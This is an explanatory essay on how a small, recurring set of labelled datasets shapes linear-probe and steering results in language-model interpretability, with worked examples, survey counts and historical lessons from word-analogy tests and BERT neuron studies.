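# How a small set of probing datasets shapes what interpretability claims to know

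## What does a linear probe measure, and what does its dataset decide?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. In language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another, researchers often study whether the model's internal numbers carry information about a concept, such as whether a sentence is true or a film review is favourable, and in what form. Their usual tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from these numbers. Training a probe requires labelled examples, which researchers have repeatedly drawn from a fairly small stock of datasets. A probe's result therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, and it is harder than it looks to tell which is responsible.

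A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. It then processes these vectors in layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so each token's vector comes to depend on more of the text before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which a concept is said to vary.

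### Training a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the tool its name. They worked on image recognition and compared probes to thermometers, because a researcher can put one at every layer and take readings without disturbing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe on the first block of layers misclassified 94% of validation images, and a probe on the last block misclassified 31%. Later layers can't add information about the image, since everything in them comes from earlier layers, so the improvement comes from a change in the information's format. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion, which nobody could quickly recognise from a printout of the file's raw code. A linear probe measures format in the sense that it tests whether a flat boundary through activation space separates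 the examples with one label from the rest.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built a probe to detect harmful requests, starting with 450 prompts labelled "safe" or "unsafe". He ran each prompt through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, and averaged them over the last eight tokens to get one vector per prompt. He then fitted a linear classifier to most of these vectors and tested it on the rest. The details vary between studies. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, probed for the truth of short statements and used the activation at the full stop that ends each one.

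Two ways of fitting the classifier recur throughout this literature. Logistic regression turns an activation x into a probability:

P(label = 1 given x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in the activation x, b is an offset, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The probe predicts label 1 when the score w·x + b is above zero. The weights define the probe's direction, and the score depends only on the activation's position along that direction, so moving x at right angles to w does not change the score.

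Difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, needs no training loop:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

μ⁺ is the average activation of the examples with label 1 and μ⁻ the average of the others. To get a yes or no answer, the researcher needs a threshold as well; *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, puts it halfway between the two averages as measured along w.

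Logistic regression and difference of means can give different directions even on clean data. Suppose the model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression then tilts its weight vector w away from the unrelated feature because this separates the classes more cleanly, so w no longer points along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark prefer difference of means for this reason. Classifying well and estimating the model's own direction are separate goals, though papers often report success at the first as if it were success at the second.

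### Scoring it

A probe needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to train it. With 450 points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can fit almost any labelling, including a random one, so accuracy on the training examples means very little.

Accuracy is the share of test examples on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC in some papers) measures only ranking, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that positives score below negatives more often than above them.

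The two measures can give very different results when the data change. Tsatsos trained probes on four models using one collection of prompts, XSTest, and tested them on another. The probes still ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84. But a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second collection, because these received lower scores overall.

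In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one dataset and then score it, unchanged, on another. The usual alternative is to hold back about a fifth of the original dataset for testing. This guards against memorisation, but the held-back examples share any quirks in the dataset because the same people wrote them using the same procedure.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most probing work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

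The exact claim of the hypothesis is less settled. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong form, in which all or nearly all of the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some or many of them are. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, because many examples of linear features are poor evidence about everything else in the network. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which some arrange in a spiral.

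By contrast, no counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defender can always reply that the failed concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is not testable when stated so generally, and that a claim is testable only if it specifies a model M, a layer l, a feature f and a dataset D (strictly, the distribution of inputs from which the dataset is sampled).

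Each of the four can change the answer. For the feature, their example is OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%. For the dataset, they point to gender. One study tests whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another examines gender bias in sentences about nurses. Both might report a gender direction, but the two directions may not be the same.

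Their definition then says that a feature is linearly represented at layer l of model M over D if there exist weights W and an offset b such that

average over x from D of ℓ( W·h(x) + b, y(x) ) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation, y(x) the correct label, ℓ a penalty for errors, and ε the amount of error that the researcher is willing to tolerate. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is one minus the accuracy. With ε at 0.05, the claim amounts to saying that some linear probe gets 95% of D right.

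Lee and colleagues call this representation formation, the step from input to activation, and distinguish it from representation use, the step from activation to output. To test a claim about use, researchers need to edit the activation along the feature and check that the model's output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed. A common edit is to add a steering vector, a direction chosen to push the output one way.

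A model can form a representation of a property without using it, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) and many earlier papers point out. The evidence on how often models use the representations they form is mixed, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed experiments on both sides. In one, researchers used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to subjects. In another, researchers removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing an easily probed property could do little harm to the model's predictions. The model may not even need to learn a representation for a probe to succeed. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a wide enough random network also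 permits accurate linear readouts, which is one reason researchers run controls.

### A worked example

The role of D is easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model's activations have just two numbers, (t, 2s), where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for ordinary wording and −1 for odd wording. These conditions are nearly ideal for a probe, because there is no noise and truth has its own coordinate.

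Now suppose that in the training data every true statement has ordinary wording and every false one has odd wording, so s = t. The true statements all sit at (1, 2) and the false ones at (−1, −2). The difference of means is (2, 4), which is the direction (1, 2). Applied to any activation, this direction gives the score

1 × t + 2 × 2s = t + 4s

with the threshold at zero. Wording counts four times as much as truth. On three kinds of test data, with equal numbers of true and false statements, the probe does as follows.

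| Test data | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording matches truth (s = t) | 5 | −5 | 100% | 1 |
| Wording independent of truth | 5 or −3 | 3 or −5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Wording opposite to truth (s = −t) | −3 | 3 | 0% | 0 |

In the middle row, the AUROC is 0.75 because the true statement outscores the false one in three of the four possible pairings. The exception pairs a true statement scoring −3 with a false one scoring 3. The model is the same in all three rows. If the researcher instead trains the probe on data in which half the statements of each class have ordinary wording, the second coordinate averages out, the difference of means becomes (2, 0), and the probe's direction is (1, 0). Its score is then t, and it is right every time on all three kinds of data.

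Wording is a confound here, meaning that it varies with the label, so a probe can use it in place of the concept. Testing on a held-out fifth of the training data would not have exposed this, because both directions, (1, 2) and (1, 0), get 100% on the first kind of data.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect, either. If wording matches truth in 90% of the training statements, difference of means gives the score t + 3.2s, so the probe classifies by wording alone. It would score 90% on similar data, which many researchers would be happy to report, although using only the truth coordinate would give 100%. For these activations, wording outweighs truth when the two agree in more than 62.5% of the training statements.

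Logistic regression also puts weight on wording when s = t, although it is free to use the clean coordinate alone. Run for long enough on separable data, it approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points. A boundary based on truth alone leaves a gap of 1 on each side, while the slanted one leaves √5, about 2.2. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a general version of this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Even when a concept's own features suffice for perfect accuracy, a widest-gap probe puts weight on a correlated feature if that feature separates the classes among the examples closest to the boundary. Exceptions in the training data help. In the 90% case, logistic regression without a penalty on its weights would eventually settle on (1, 0), because the exceptions are now among the closest points. With the usual penalty,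 some weight stays on wording.

The first model had a truth coordinate, but the probe missed it. A second model, with activations (0, 2s), has no truth coordinate, yet a probe trained on data where s = t also gets 100% on that data. By the definition above, truth is linearly represented in both models over that dataset, but in the second model this no longer holds once D includes statements whose wording and truth are independent. High accuracy on the first dataset therefore doesn't show whether a model represents truth or only wording, or, if it does represent truth, whether the probe found the truth coordinate.

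A failed transfer test is ambiguous in the same way. On data where wording is independent of truth, the confounded probe has 50% accuracy in both models, although only the first model represents truth (AUROC does differ, at 0.75 in the first and 0.5 in the second). The failure counts against the probe's direction, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Testing that requires training a new probe on better data.

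Retraining a probe on each dataset can also mislead. The definition requires only that some W exist for a given D, so W may differ between datasets. In the second model, a probe trained where s = t and another trained where s = −t each get 100% on their own dataset, but their directions are exactly opposed. Two papers could report these results as a replication. A transfer test is stricter because it requires the same direction to work on both datasets.

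Experiments that test whether a model uses a probe's direction have the same problem. Adding twice the direction (1, 2) to the false statement at (−1, −2) moves it to (1, 2), which changes both the truth and wording coordinates. If the model's output then changes, either coordinate could be the cause. Kumar and colleagues raise the same objection to experiments that remove a concept by deleting a probe's direction, because deleting a confounded probe's direction also removes part of the other feature.

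Real activations are noisier than this, but such reversals do occur. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.95 for statements of the form "The Spanish word X means Y", but −0.89 for the same statements with "not" inserted, because the most likely ending now makes the statement false. They also trained a probe on text unrelated to facts, labelled only by whether its last token was likely or unlikely. This probe classified the Spanish statements accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where likely text tends to be false. To fix this, they trained probes on statements together with their opposites, as in the balanced version of the toy example, which improved average accuracy on other datasets.

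*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) suggests that, besides likelihood, a probe might be measuring compliance, meaning whether a reply does what the prompt asked. In most question-and-answer data, a true reply is also compliant. It is non-compliant only when the prompt asks for a wrong answer.

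## Which datasets recur, and how concentrated is their use?

A small group of datasets recurs in recent work on how language models represent truth, sentiment and harm. Researchers built most of them for other purposes, such as training sentiment classifiers or testing whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests. Interpretability researchers adopted them because the labels matched a concept they wanted to study. The table lists the main ones, with rounded sizes.

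| Dataset | Year | Size | Labels | Original purpose | Typical use in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria–Mitchell statements | 2023 | 6,000 statements | True or false | Testing whether activations reveal that a statement is false | Training truth probes |
| Marks–Tegmark statements | 2023 | About a dozen sets of 350 to 32,000 statements | Mostly true or false | Looking for a truth direction | Training truth probes and transfer-testing them |
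| TruthfulQA | 2021 | 817 questions | Correct and incorrect answers | Measuring whether models repeat popular misconceptions | Probing and steering truthfulness |
| CounterFact | 2022 | 22,000 facts | A true and a false ending for each | Testing methods that edit a model's stored facts | Locating facts; training truth probes |
| SST-2 | 2013 | 70,000 phrases and sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative | Training sentiment classifiers | Probing and steering sentiment |
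| IMDB | 2011 | 50,000 film reviews | Positive or negative | Training sentiment classifiers | Probing and steering sentiment |
| SNLI | 2015 | 570,000 sentence pairs | Whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither | Training and testing models on inference | Probing for relations between sentences |
| MultiNLI | 2017 | 433,000 sentence pairs | As in SNLI | Extending SNLI to more kinds of text | As for SNLI, and testing transfer from it |
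| Model-written evaluations | 2022 | More than 150 sets of questions | Which answer fits a trait, such as wanting wealth | Finding unwanted behaviour in models | Building steering vectors |
| AdvBench | 2023 | 500 instructions | All harmful | Testing attacks on a model's safety training | The harmful half of harm and refusal data |
| Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 instructions | None | Teaching a model to follow instructions | The harmless half of the same data |
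| XSTest | 2023 | 450 prompts | Safe or unsafe | Detecting needless refusals | Training and testing harm probes |

These datasets are less varied than the number of rows suggests. Marks and Tegmark adapted some of their statements from Azaria and Mitchell's set and others from CounterFact, so a probe that succeeds on two of these collections may be succeeding partly on the same sentences. SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews, and MultiNLI largely repeats the SNLI procedure on a wider range of texts.

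Neither AdvBench nor Alpaca has two classes, so researchers looking for a refusal direction often take harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The label then matches the source dataset exactly, so any other difference between the datasets, such as topic, phrasing or length, is a potential confound, as odd wording was in the worked example above.

### Three papers from 2026

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) asked whether models store a concept in an activation's direction or in its length. They trained one probe on ordinary activations, another on activations rescaled to the same length, and a third on the length alone. The second probe worked about as well as the first, and the third was close to useless. These results held in seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and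 on four datasets: TruthfulQA, SST-2, IMDB and CivilComments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity. The four datasets cover three concepts, since SST-2 and IMDB both test sentiment in film reviews. The evidence therefore covers a much wider range of models than of concepts, and Aparin and Gaintseva limit their conclusion to the concepts they studied.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied which internal features of a model drive a probe's score. They chose four "widely studied" concepts, using SST-2 for sentiment, the Marks–Tegmark statements for truth, and paired texts for toxicity. They had no ready-made label for reasoning, so they contrasted multi-step questions from one question-answering dataset with single-fact questions from another. This pairing raises the same worry as AdvBench and Alpaca. One feature contributed to the probe's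 score on 71 of the reasoning prompts and none of the single-fact prompts, and comparisons such as "formal or casual" activated it. The feature seems to respond to how a question is phrased, so the "reasoning" probe may partly detect a question format.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, used three concepts from the model-written evaluations: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), wealth-seeking and myopia (preferring short-term rewards). They also used a refusal dataset and TruthfulQA. Researchers who steer models usually assume that a direction that detects a concept will also promote it when added to the activations. Torop and colleagues found exceptions for all five concepts in all three models they tested. One wealth-seeking direction in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding it made the model less likely to pick the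 wealth-seeking answer. These exceptions are harder to blame on unusual data because other researchers had already relied on the same assumption with these datasets.

### How often researchers steer the same concepts

The clearest numbers on concentration come from research on steering, and they are broken down by concept, not by dataset. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers in which researchers control a model by editing its internal representations. For each concept targeted in at least five papers, they counted successful and failed experiments. Success meant a significant improvement over the unedited model on the experiment's own measure.

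| Concept | Successes | Failures | Share of all 85 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 17 | 1 | 21% |
| Harmfulness | 17 | 0 | 20% |
| Toxicity | 16 | 0 | 19% |
| Fairness | 11 | 0 | 13% |
| Refusal | 10 | 1 | 13% |
| Sentiment | 7 | 0 | 8% |
| Privacy | 5 | 0 | 6% |
| Total | 83 | 2 | 100% |

The overall success rate is 98%. Truthfulness, harmfulness and toxicity account for 51 of the 85 experiments. These categories overlap, since Wehner and colleagues describe harmfulness as including toxic output and leaks of private data.

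They warn that the success rate "should be viewed critically" because researchers are less likely to publish failed experiments. They still regard the counts as evidence that steering works for these concepts, and I think a rough calculation supports both points.

Suppose researchers published every success but only one failure in ten. The two published failures would then imply twenty in total, and the real success rate would be 83 out of 103, or 81%. The rate would be 50% if researchers published only about one failure in forty. Unpublished failures could make steering look much more reliable than it is, but they would have to be very common to explain the whole result.

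A second bias comes from the choice of concepts. Wehner and colleagues say that truthfulness, harmfulness and toxicity are popular partly because they matter for chatbots, but also because they seem well suited to steering and appeared in influential early papers. If researchers keep returning to concepts that have already worked, the success rate will be high even if they publish every failure. Studies also reuse the same data. AdvBench and HarmfulQA are among the most popular datasets for harm, so the 17 successes on harmfulness are not independent tests.

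The survey also sorts papers by type of concept, including rarer ones, and this broader tally has 107 successes and 14 failures. Only two failed experiments involved the seven common concepts, so if both tallies use the same records, at least 12 of the 14 failures must involve rarer concepts. Steering a model to carry out a task, such as a particular kind of classification, failed in 4 of 15 cases. Published failures may be rarer for the common concepts because those concepts are easier to steer, or because a failure on one of them looks more like a mistake and goes unpublished.

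### How often researchers assume linearity

Use of the linear representation hypothesis has also grown quickly. Lee and colleagues found 149 new papers using the phrase in 2024, and 612 in total by the end of 2025. They sorted a selection of these papers by how they use the hypothesis. Thirty-eight assume it to justify a method, such as a linear probe or a steering vector, 11 offer examples that support it, and six offer counterexamples. Two of these papers both assume and support it. The selection covers only a small part of the 612, so these counts don't give a reliable ratio for the field, but Lee and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of papers mainly assume the hypothesis.

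A paper that assumes linearity can still be correct about its own model and data, but it can't show that a linear method was the right choice unless it also tries a nonlinear one. The supporting examples are more varied than those in the steering counts. They include the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, political perspective, sentiment and truthfulness. Many of these features, though, are each supported by only one study.

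### Is this unusual for machine learning?

Researchers in most of machine learning converge on popular datasets. Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, matched 17,495 papers to the public datasets they used. In every field they examined, more than half of the papers used at least one of that field's five most popular datasets. In robotics, nearly half used the same driving dataset, KITTI. These figures are approximate. The matching rule missed some uses, which lowers the figures, but it also left out papers whose datasets were not indexed on Papers With Code, which probably raises them.

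*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same index to measure how unevenly researchers spread their attention. The most popular 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the top 5% matched the rest. Older datasets have had longer to accumulate users, which explains part of this unevenness. But use was still very uneven among language datasets with first results in 2018, where the top 22% matched the rest.

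Dataset use has also become more concentrated. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined dataset use from 2015 to 2020 in a collection that Koch (2023) puts at 43,140 papers. It found that communities working on the same task were converging on fewer and fewer datasets. Language processing was an exception, according to Ott and colleagues, because researchers there introduced and used new datasets more than average.

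*AgentExpt* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) linked 108,825 conference papers to 68,316 datasets through about 327,000 uses, an average of about three datasets per paper. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports an average of 2.9 in recommender systems research, where a few popular datasets dominate and many others are rarely used. The three interpretability papers above each used four or five concepts or datasets, so they were not narrow by this standard.

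The same degree of concentration can matter more in interpretability, however. Vision researchers mainly use a popular dataset to check whether a new method beats older ones, while probing researchers use the dataset to define the concept. If most truth probes learn from short statements about cities and companies, then "truth" in this literature largely means whatever separates true statements of that kind from false ones.

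### Older probing work covered more ground

The best evidence that probing does not always rely on a narrow set of datasets comes from research on grammar and meaning. For *Holmes* (2024), Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and found 274 studies that probed language models for linguistic properties. These studies covered 161 models and 289 tasks, such as identifying parts of speech. Waldis and colleagues then built a benchmark of 208 datasets, on topics ranging from word structure to how the parts of a text fit together.

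These numbers cover the whole literature, and individual studies were much narrower. Only three models had been tested on more than 20% of the tasks, and part-of-speech tagging was the only task tried on more than 20% of the models. Much of the concentration was in the choice of model. Researchers had run 72% of the tasks on BERT, an early language model from Google, and the ten most popular models accounted for 80% of all mentions. The 208 datasets are also not fully separate, because Waldis and colleagues derived many of them from established resources such as OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text.

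Papers that proposed new probing methods used the narrowest range of tasks, 36 in total, compared with 202 for papers about particular linguistic properties. Part of the gap is because there were fewer method papers, about 34 (12.5% of the studies) compared with about 142. But the method papers also used fewer distinct tasks per paper, roughly 1 compared with 1.4. A smaller group of papers should repeat tasks less, so the method papers do seem to have relied more on familiar tasks.

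This narrowness therefore seems to be a feature of recent work on abstract concepts more than of probing in general. Linguists had spent decades annotating text for grammar before anyone probed a neural network, but nobody had built comparable collections for honesty or harm. Even the recent work covers some less common concepts. Wehner and colleagues describe a dataset with examples of 500 topics, and six of the papers they reviewed steered grammatical features.

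This comparison is indirect. Wehner and colleagues counted steered concepts, Lee and colleagues counted uses of a phrase, and Waldis and colleagues counted linguistic tasks and models. None of them measured the share of recent probing papers that train or test on SST-2, TruthfulQA or the Marks–Tegmark statements, which would be direct evidence. The evidence for concentration is good for concepts but weaker for individual datasets.

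### Why researchers reuse datasets

Datasets recur partly out of habit. Li and colleagues describe researchers as starting from a few closely related papers and finding their datasets there. A researcher who wants to improve on a published truth probe will naturally start with its data, and reviewers are likely to ask for the comparison.

New datasets are also hard to produce. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that labelling data for a single concept can take substantial human effort, and that researchers can only label concepts they have defined precisely. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), a study of image classifiers, tested each explanation method in only one setting because it lacked suitable datasets for more.

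A reused dataset has often had more scrutiny than a new one. Many people have read the examples in TruthfulQA, and in 2025 two of its makers, working with James Chua, released an improved version of its multiple-choice questions. But this scrutiny applies to the original labels. When a researcher combines two datasets to create a new contrast, such as reasoning versus single-fact questions, nobody has checked whether the combination isolates the intended concept.

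Keeping to a few concepts can make the labels even better. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests whether interpretability methods can find known concepts and separate them from one another. It covers only four concepts and uses sentences generated at random from a set of grammatical rules. Because the rules determine every sentence, the researchers know the correct label for many properties of each one and can work out exactly when and why a method confuses two concepts, which no collection of film reviews allows. However, the sentences are much less varied than ordinary text, and the paper leaves it to larger benchmarks to measure how often methods fail in practice.

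Papers that use the same dataset don't always produce comparable results, although comparability is the most common argument for sharing datasets. Aparin and Gaintseva steered whole layers and scored TruthfulQA by multiple choice. For their main comparison of steering methods, Torop and colleagues steered attention heads, which are smaller components within a layer, and had another language model grade the written answers. The two papers' TruthfulQA scores therefore can't be compared. Wehner and colleagues often couldn't tell which steering method was best because there were too few unbiased comparisons. Where several papers did compare methods directly, the results were useful. Difference of means performed best in six of the seven papers that compared ways of finding a direction.

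Sharkey and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off in choosing which networks to study. Biologists have learned a great deal by concentrating on a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, because they can check each other's results and share tools. Interpretability researchers could benefit similarly by agreeing on a few networks, but they might end up with methods that fail in more realistic settings. The argument applies fairly well to datasets, except that biologists chose fruit flies partly in the hope that they resembled other animals, while few probing papers argue that film reviews resemble other expressions of sentiment.

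Sharkey and colleagues call a related problem "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They apply the term to circuit discovery, which traces the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Researchers deliberately chose tasks that were simple to define and study, which made circuit discovery look easier than it is on arbitrary tasks, where attempts went less well.

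They don't make this charge against probing datasets, but these are selected in a similar way. Researchers can only probe for a concept that someone has labeled, and labels are easy to get where an answer key already exists. Film reviews come with star ratings, and a reference table lists which country a city is in, but no such table exists for whether a chatbot's answer is evasive.

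## What did word analogies and BERT neurons show about relying on one dataset?

Language researchers ran into the problem of relying on one dataset before probes for truth and harm became popular. In the 2010s, many took high scores on one set of word analogies as a sign that word vectors encode relations as directions, but a leading method's accuracy fell from 80% to 29% on a broader set. In 2021, a team at Google found that a neuron in BERT seemed to represent one concept in questions from a website, another in Wikipedia and a third in novels.

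### The king and queen test

A word vector, or word embedding, is a fixed list of numbers for a word. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn these lists from how often words occur near each other in large amounts of text. Unlike an activation, a word vector doesn't change with the surrounding sentence, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors can solve analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", we take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman" and look for the nearest word, which should be "queen". If the difference between the two vectors in a pair, called the offset, is roughly the same for all pairs in a relation, the relation corresponds to a direction. The test therefore relied on an idea similar to the later linear representation hypothesis.

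For a question of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", the method returns

x* = the word x that maximises cos(x, a* − a + b)

where cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Accuracy is the share of questions for which x* is the expected word. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 300,000 words would score almost nothing, so even a moderate accuracy looks impressive.

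Mikolov's team released a set of 19,544 analogy questions, known as the Google test set, which became the standard benchmark. The questions are spread very unevenly across 14 relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) pointed out in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* that two categories linking capitals to countries supply 57% of the questions about meaning and world knowledge.

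The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), built to replace the Google set, has 40 relations, ten in each of four types, with 50 word pairs per relation. Its scoring is more lenient in one respect, since it accepts several answers where more than one is reasonable. But the same GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored only 28.5% on BATS.

A follow-up, *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), reported accuracy for each type of relation. Skip-Gram is a version of word2vec, and the last column shows results from a different method, explained below.

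| Type of relation | Example | GloVe, offset | Skip-Gram, offset | Skip-Gram, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | follow : following | 59.9% | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| World knowledge | Athens : Greece | 31.5% | 26.5% | 43.6% |
| Word meaning | car : engine | 10.9% | 9.1% | 15.4% |
| Word formation | argue : argument | 10.2% | 11.2% | 45.6% |

Accuracy was highest for inflections and a few factual relations. In a simpler model that Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts, accuracy was 77% for capitals and 71% for regular plurals, but zero for animals and their shelters (fox : den). It was only 25% for the male–female relation, which includes king and queen.

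About 12 points of the drop come from the Google set's uneven mix of questions. In the follow-up, GloVe scored 79.6% on that set when every question counted equally, but 67.8% when every relation did, because questions about capitals no longer dominated. The remaining 40 or so points, down to 28.1% on BATS, come from different relations and word pairs.

Vectors can still encode a relation when an analogy fails. Drozd and colleagues also tried a method that learns from many pairs. To find the capital of France, it trains a logistic regression classifier to recognise capital cities, much as a researcher would train a probe, then picks a word that the classifier accepts and that is close to "France". On word formation, this method raised Skip-Gram's accuracy from 11% to 46%. The vectors contained the information, but not as an offset that one pair of words could reveal. Accuracy on word meaning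 stayed below 20% with every method they tried, perhaps because synonyms have no common class for a classifier to learn.

### The excluded words

Even the high scores depended on an easily overlooked rule that normally excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016) removed this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word to a* − a + b was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. At most 2% of the answers could be right, compared with an average accuracy of 60% under the usual rule.

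This happens because the words in a pair often have similar vectors, so the offset is short. Adding it to b gives a point still close to b, and once b is excluded, the word chosen may just be b's nearest neighbour. For plurals, that neighbour is usually the right answer. Linzen found that picking the word nearest to b, with no offset, solved 70% of the plural questions. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45%.

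The rule is reasonable, and a person solving the analogy would follow it too. But it makes accuracy depend both on whether the offsets are consistent and on whether the answer happens to lie near a word in the question. Linzen separated the two by reversing the questions. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy on US cities and their states fell from 69% to 17% when the question asked for the city instead of the state. Many cities share a state, so their offsets can't all match.

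The offsets did contribute something, since the full method beat the nearest-neighbour baseline in every category, by 36 percentage points on average. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that compares correctly paired words with shuffled pairs. The BATS relations scored above chance, but only slightly for those about meaning and world knowledge. The paper attributes some of the earlier success on world knowledge to a coarser pattern. If countries cluster in one region and capitals in another, any step from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, even if the capital belongs to a different country.

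BATS is still in use. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) applied it to newer models with several scoring methods, including one that ignores the offset and picks the nearest word.

### One unit, three meanings

Unlike word analogy tests, much interpretability research starts without known answers. A researcher picks a unit in a network, finds the inputs that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the result depends on which dataset the inputs come from.

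Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the final-layer activation of a special token that BERT places at the start, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. This activation consists of 768 numbers, and they called each one a neuron.

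Neuron 221 activated most strongly on Quora questions about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and described events such as a wartime air battle. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one of these sources could easily have labeled the neuron with confidence.

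To find out how common this is, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences with the highest values for a neuron, the sentences with the highest scores along a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew the source of each set but not which of the three kinds it was. Two people judged every set, and the table shows how often both found a pattern, neither did, or they disagreed.

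| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences produced so few. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources, and random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. This is a problem for anyone who names neurons by this method, because they could have named random directions just as readily.

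The samples were small, and one annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction while another found 1.6. The average of 2.5 is therefore rough, but annotator habits alone seem unlikely to explain three meanings as different as those of neuron 221.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues explained the illusion by distinguishing three ways in which a model might arrange a concept in activation space.

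If mathematics is a global concept, moving in the same direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. If it is a dataset-level concept, this works only in the region where a particular dataset's sentences lie. If it is a local concept, sentences about mathematics cluster together, but no consistent direction through the space leads to more of them.

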